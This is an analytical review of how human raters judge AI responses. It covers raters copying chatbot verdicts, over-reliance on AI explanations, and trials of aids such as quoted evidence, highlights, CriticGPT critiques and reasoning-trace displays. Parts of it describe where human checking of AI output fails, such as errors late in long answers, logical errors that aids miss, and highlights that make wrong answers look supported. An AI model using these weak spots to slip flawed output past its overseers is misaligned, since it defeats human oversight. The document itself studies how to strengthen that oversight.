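The indices would mostly miss raters who copy a chatbot's verdicts. A chatbot that judges the content won't produce long runs of choices for one side, and it will often give the same verdict when asked again. Li (2025), in *Old Experience Helps*, had three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 classify 816 biomedical papers, then reordered the options or reversed the question. Between 5% and 25% of the labels changed, and the larger models were more stable. Comparing answers is a different task from labelling abstracts, but a rater who copied verdicts that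 stable would look more consistent than the people in the three-day retest.

Copying a chatbot's answer may raise a rater's accuracy. GPT-4o with web search was right more often than people were on Findeis and colleagues' planted-error pairs. A developer who only wants to know which answer has the wrong date might not mind the copying, but one who wants to know what people prefer is paying for a person's opinion and getting a model's. If many raters consult the same chatbot, its mistakes and preferences will recur across their votes and look like agreement among the raters.

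One way to catch raters who copy a chatbot's answers might be to run the popular chatbots on the same pairs and pick out the pairs where the chatbots' verdict differs from most people's. On 20 such pairs, an honest rater might agree with the chatbot six times and a copier 18 times. This should work best when raters paste in the task unchanged. A rater who uses a less common chatbot, or asks it only about the facts and then decides for herself, would be much harder to tell from a careful rater.

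## Interfaces that reduce the reading

Raters who paste both responses into a chatbot are trying to read less. Developers can openly help them do this by showing less text, breaking it into pieces, or pointing to the parts worth checking. Some of these designs have made people faster or more accurate. But raters may accept a summary or highlight without checking it, just as they might have accepted the answer itself. If they do, raters who rely on the same aid will all miss whatever it leaves out.

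### When checking is worth the effort

Researchers use the term "over-reliance" for accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts a mistaken diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms.

Experiments have repeatedly found that people accept an AI's wrong answers at least as often with an explanation as without one. Some researchers attribute this to bias or misplaced trust. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue instead that people weigh the effort of checking against the value of a right answer, and accept the AI's answer when checking isn't worth it. They think earlier explanations failed because they didn't make checking easier. For example, reading an explanation of the answer to a comprehension question takes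 about as much work as reading the passage.

Suppose a rater thinks 10% of answers are wrong and loses $0.50 whenever she accepts a wrong one. Checking is worth up to 5 cents, or 12 seconds of work at $15 an hour, so she would do a ten-second check but skip a one-minute check. Raising the loss to $2.50 would make the one-minute check just worthwhile. If she comes to believe that only 1% of answers are wrong, neither check is worth her time with either loss.

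Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with people who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI.

| Study | People | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Difficulty of the maze | Explanations made no difference on easy mazes and reduced over-reliance on harder ones |
| 2 and 3 | 340 and 286 | Effort needed to use the explanation | Easier explanations reduced over-reliance more |
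| 4 | 114 | Pay for a correct answer | Higher pay reduced over-reliance |
| 5 | 76 | Maze difficulty and type of explanation, to see what explanations were worth to people in money | People put a higher value on easy explanations, and on explanations of hard mazes |

The paper's total of 731 people is less than the sum of its five studies, so some people must appear in more than one study.

The researchers set the difficulty and the pay, so their results are good evidence that both affect how often people accept wrong advice. But mazes suit the theory unusually well, because a person can see at once whether an AI's route runs through a wall. Few claims in a 900-word answer are that easy to check.

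Another approach is to force people to think, for example by making them wait before they see the AI's explanation. In an earlier experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe, this made people accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. People did best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

### Showing less text

The simplest way to reduce the reading is to ask the model for shorter answers. Cutting both responses in a pair from 900 words to 300 would save about five minutes at the average reading speed. The same number of checks would also be more likely to catch an error. If an answer contains two false claims and a rater checks five claims at random, the chance of missing both is 88% when the answer has 80 claims and 55% when it has 20. None of the trials in this section shortened the answers, so these benefits are predictions from arithmetic.

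The risk of showing raters a short version depends on what users see. If users get the same short answer, the main risk is that it leaves out a qualification they needed. If users get the long answer, raters who read only a summary are approving text they have never seen, and a false date in the sixth paragraph may not appear in that summary.

Difference views hide what two responses have in common, much as code review tools show only the lines that changed. If two 900-word responses share 700 words, a rater has to read about 400 words instead of 1,800, which takes under two minutes instead of seven and a half. But two models answering the same prompt rarely use the same sentences, so software that compares wording would mark nearly everything as different. Another model would have to list the differences in substance. *AIR* (2025) describes AI annotators that list the differences between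 two responses before scoring them. A search found no trials with human raters.

A difference view would hide any error that both responses contain. That does little harm if the rater only picks the better response, since the error counts equally against both, but it does more if she also scores correctness, because both would then get a high score. And if a model writes the list of differences, any difference it overlooks can't affect the vote.

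### Judging one piece at a time

When raters in a study by Krishna and colleagues judged summaries clause by clause, they agreed more closely than when they scored whole summaries, and they caught at least 86% of the planted errors. This method makes skipping harder because each clause needs its own verdict, and it lets a developer divide a long answer among several raters, but it doesn't reduce the total reading.

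Raters who judge individual clauses can miss problems that no single clause contains. If an answer about a painkiller gives the right dose but omits a warning about alcohol, every clause passes. Two clauses can also contradict each other even though each looks reasonable alone. If ten raters judge five clauses each, quite possibly nobody sees both.

The tool by Findeis and colleagues breaks an answer into single facts, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, and searches the web for support. They tested it on AI judges, not people. It helped GPT-4o a great deal when the prompt was simple, but with longer instructions GPT-4o already reached 78% accuracy and the tool added only two percentage points. The rewriting could also introduce mistakes, such as filling in the wrong man or the wrong year when it rewrites "He resigned that year."

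Translation researchers often have raters mark the faulty passages, or spans, before giving an overall score. According to *Error Span Annotation* (2024), raters took a median of 29 seconds per paragraph this way, compared with 38 seconds under an older scheme that also made them classify each error. The times are rough because some raters took breaks of several hours. Both schemes involve marking errors, so the comparison doesn't show how either compares with giving a score alone.

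Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had software mark likely errors in advance. Time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31, and rating quality stayed the same. They also found little sign of raters simply accepting the software's marks. However, if the software marks more passages than raters would have, time per marked error falls even if raters spend just as long on each text. Translations are also a favourable case, because the rater has the original beside a short text and can check a mark quickly.

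How useful it is to mark errors in advance depends on the model that marks them. On the longer hotel descriptions in the study by Schmidtová and colleagues, GPT-4o marked 258 passages as errors, Google's Gemma 3 marked 85, and two groups of crowd workers marked 176 and 154. OpenAI's o3-mini marked very few, but most of its marks were correct. A rater who starts from GPT-4o's marks has to remove many false ones, while a rater who starts from o3-mini's sees few marks and may assume the rest of the text is fine.

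In a sample of 60 of the crowd workers' own marks, only 28 identified real errors. Two of those errors were serious enough that a client would probably have asked for compensation or the company's reputation would have suffered.

### Questions about the later part of a text

Comprehension questions penalize skipping instead of reducing the reading, which should also work according to the cost account. Raters in PreferRead skipped more words towards the end of a response, so the questions should cover the end.

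A few questions would be enough to identify a rater who never reads the last third of a response. Suppose one item in ten ends with a four-option question about that part. Over 100 items, such a rater would guess about two or three of the ten questions correctly, and would have less than a one in 2,000 chance of getting eight or more. If each question took 20 seconds, the ten would add less than four minutes to a job with over 13 hours of reading.

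Raters who can still see the response would learn to search it for the answer to a comprehension question and read only one sentence. Hiding the response prevents this but turns the question into a memory test, which a careful rater may fail after reading 1,900 words. A rater can also know what a paragraph claims without checking whether it is true, so these questions measure reading, and a project would still need planted errors to measure checking.

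### Evidence beside the claims

To check a fact, a rater has to find a source, find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. An interface can find the source and passage and leave the comparison to the rater. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this idea at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Raters judged whether single sentences from Gemini's responses were accurate. For each sentence, an AI model searched the web, quoted passages as evidence, reasoned about the claims, and gave a verdict with a confidence level. The researchers divided the raters into ten groups of about 72 people. Nine groups saw different parts of this output, and the tenth worked without help.

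They analysed the 280 of the 1,918 sentences on which the AI was least confident. It was right on only 60.5% of them. The table shows how often raters were right.

| What raters saw | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Clearly worse than with no help |
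| All of these plus the confidence level | 84% | Clearly worse than with no help |
| Two opposing arguments, each with a verdict | No clear change | No clear change |

Quoted evidence helped raters when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. It was the only form of help that clearly improved their overall accuracy, to 73.3%. The paper puts unaided accuracy at 69.3%, but the numbers in its table imply about 67%, so the gain was between four and six points. A likely reason is that raters can accept a verdict without thinking further, but have to compare a quotation with the claim to use it.

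An earlier experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had a similar result. When ChatGPT's explanation of a claim was wrong, people who saw it judged the claim correctly 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people with no help and 54% for people who saw retrieved passages instead. People spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, so the wrong explanations don't seem to have made them suspicious.

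In Jain and colleagues' trial, unaided raters' accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. By then, quoted evidence no longer helped, and raters were less accurate with the AI's full output than without help. People who have learned to find good sources probably gain little when software finds them.

Showing raters evidence didn't obviously save time either. In a follow-up round, raters with evidence judged 14.8 sentences an hour, or about four minutes each, compared with an average of 14.2 an hour across the ten groups. At that speed, a 900-word response with 45 sentences would take about three hours.

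Highlighting is quicker to use but seems riskier. In *HoT* (2025), a model highlighted the facts from the question that supported its reasoning, and people decided whether its answer was right. With the highlights they took 47 seconds per answer instead of 62. They judged 84.5% of the right answers correctly, up from 78.8%, but caught only 54.8% of the wrong ones, fewer than without highlights. The highlights seem to have made every answer look better supported. An experiment in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) also fits this explanation. People tended to rate correct claims about data as more accurate when the claims came with links to the supporting data, which is an improvement only if the links don't also make people more confident in false claims.

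### Written critiques

A critique points out possible faults in an answer, so the rater can check those first. Saunders, Yeh and Wu (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to write critiques of summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws in summaries that other people had written to mislead. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques.

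In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that reviews code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code for it to find. Human reviewers, who were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, caught far fewer of the planted bugs than CriticGPT, even though they spent about fifty minutes per example and could run the code and look things up. The researchers blame short reviews most, then gaps in knowledge, such as of particular Python libraries, and then the difficulty of the bugs.

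Contractors who started from a review written by CriticGPT covered the serious problems much more fully than those working alone. Their reviews also contained more nitpicks and invented bugs, though fewer than CriticGPT's own reviews. The researchers found that critics listing more problems were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include false ones.

They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. Contractors checked the problems the critic claimed to find, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem seriously lowered the quality of the answer. In a separate test without critiques, a second rater found problems this serious in only 6% of answers rated flawless. The gap overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had criticised, while the 6% covers answers rated flawless in general.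 Some contractors may also have believed a false critique. Still, the results suggest that raters had passed many answers with serious faults.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a simpler aid, showing people the AI's two most likely answers, on 122 questions where the AI was unsure. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the 46 questions the AI had got right and by 5.3 points on the 76 it had got wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. When the AI was wrong, people adopted its answer more often than not, but many of them would probably have been wrong without the aid too, since accuracy on those questions didn't fall.

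Together with Jain and colleagues' results, these trials suggest that critiques and suggested answers mainly help with errors that the AI itself can find. The CriticGPT researchers also used short programs and didn't look at bugs spread across many lines, which people who read only part of the code are especially likely to miss.

### Displays for reasoning traces

Other tools let people move through a reasoning trace without reading it from top to bottom. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared plain text with three such displays. Each of 125 people saw ten solutions to school mathematics problems, all in the same format, decided whether each was right, and looked for the faulty step if it wasn't.

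| Display | Accuracy | Time per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| One step at a time, with key numbers in colour | 80.6% | 60 seconds |
| Lines resembling computer code | 82.5% | 60 seconds |
| Diagram of linked steps | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

The diagram led to about one more correct verdict in ten. But the researchers used only solutions of four to seven steps because they worried that longer ones would overburden people, so the trial left out the long traces for which these displays would matter most. We also learn little from the trial about false alarms, because 450 of the 500 solutions in the pool contained an error, and someone who judged every solution wrong would do well.

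*When the Chain Breaks* presents ReasonDiag, a tool that Chen and colleagues built after surveying users about their difficulties with long traces. It checks the facts in each sentence by searching the web and uses a logic program to test whether each step follows from earlier ones. The interface draws arcs from a faulty step to the later steps that depend on it.

Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag on two traces in sessions of about 50 minutes. On a seven-point scale, they rated it an average of 6.25 for locating wrong steps and 6.00 for judging whether a solution was correct. These are opinions given just after a guided tour, and the study had no comparison group, so they don't show that anyone found more errors than they would have in plain text. One participant complained that once many lines crossed, it was impossible to tell which steps they connected.

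The researchers also measured the tool's error detection without users, on a benchmark of 13 traces. It flagged 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of its flags were correct. At those rates, a trace with ten faulty sentences would get about 26 flags, eight of them correct, and two faulty sentences would go unflagged. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found fewer errors (66%) but raised fewer false alarms (43% of its flags were correct). Chen and colleagues prefer the extra flags because dismissing a false one takes less work than searching a whole trace for a missed error. That makes sense for a patient user, but a hurried rater who learns that seven flags in ten are false will probably stop checking them.

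*REASONINGLENS* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) groups a trace into large moves, such as splitting up the problem or abandoning an approach, and lets the user open each one to see the steps inside. AI agents then look for errors. The tool was tested on 130 traces in which GPT-5.4 had planted errors and people had reviewed them. With the strongest of five models, it found 80% of the errors, and 85% of its reports were correct. It was much worse at logical errors, finding 48% with the strongest model and 26% with the weakest. These scores don't show whether the display helps people find more errors.

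### The designs compared

The table includes only results from people. An empty cell means that the trials above didn't measure it.

| Design | Trial | Time saved | Errors caught, or accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter outputs | | | | |
| Difference views | | | | |
| Clause-by-clause judging | Krishna and colleagues | None, at 41 seconds per clause | At least 86% of planted errors, with no comparison group | At most 14% of clean summaries |
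| Marking error spans | *Error Span Annotation* | 23% per paragraph, compared with a fuller scheme | | |
| Marking error spans | Schmidtová and colleagues | | | Slightly over half of the sampled marks |
| Spans marked in advance | Zouhar and colleagues | 56% per marked error | Same rating quality | |
| Comprehension questions | | | | |
| Quoted evidence | Jain and colleagues | | Accuracy up 4 to 6 points, then no gain after practice | |
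| Highlighted facts | *HoT* | 24% | Fewer wrong answers caught | Down from 21% to 16% of right answers |
| Written critiques | McAleese and colleagues | | More complete reviews | More than people alone, fewer than the critic alone |
| Interactive solutions | Zhou and colleagues | 7% to 11% | Accuracy up 7 to 12 points | |

Only the highlighting trial compared time, missed errors and false alarms with and without the aid. People worked faster with the aid, partly because they caught fewer errors. Reporting only speed could make a harmful design look good.

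### Errors that the aid leaves out

In the CriticGPT study, contractors who started from the critic's review often kept or deleted its comments, but added their own less often. They seem to have filtered the critic's list more than they looked for problems it had missed.

Some outputs can be left to software, with no human review. Zouhar and colleagues estimate that skipping translations the software considers correct would cut costs by almost another 25%. Jain and colleagues' best system accepted the AI's verdict on 1,638 sentences and sent only the 280 uncertain ones to raters, who were shown quoted evidence. It was right on 91.3% of all sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for a majority vote of unaided raters. But these figures imply that the AI was wrong on about 125 of the sentences it kept and the raters on about 43 of theirs, so roughly three-quarters of the remaining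 mistakes were in sentences that no person would see.

This is still an improvement, since unaided raters would have made about 370 mistakes. But an aid can improve every rater's work and still leave a type of error that none of them notices. Suppose each unaided rater has a 30% chance of noticing an error, and an aid points to 80% of errors. If raters check only what the aid points to, each one catches 80% of errors instead of 30%. Across ten raters, however, the chance that at least one notices a given error falls from 97% without the aid to 80% with it.

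Votes from aided raters would also not help correct those errors. If unaided raters guess whenever they notice nothing, 65% of them will vote against a response with an error that the aid would have missed. Aided raters would split evenly, so a reward model would learn no penalty for that error. If the aid is weak on logical errors, as the trace tools are, training on aided raters' votes would do little to remove such errors.

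How often this happens depends on whether raters look beyond the aid. In Jain and colleagues' trial, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did worse when the AI was wrong, but raters who saw quoted evidence did not. Zouhar and colleagues found little blind acceptance on short translations. The problem is probably worse for long answers, because looking beyond the aid takes more work, but none of these trials tested pairs of 900-word responses.

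A developer can check for serious errors that the aid misses by giving a random sample of items to raters without the aid. If five of 100 sampled items contain such an error, the true rate is probably between 2% and 11%. These raters would need enough time to read everything, and the form should have them name each error they find, because a vote alone wouldn't show whether the aid had missed it.
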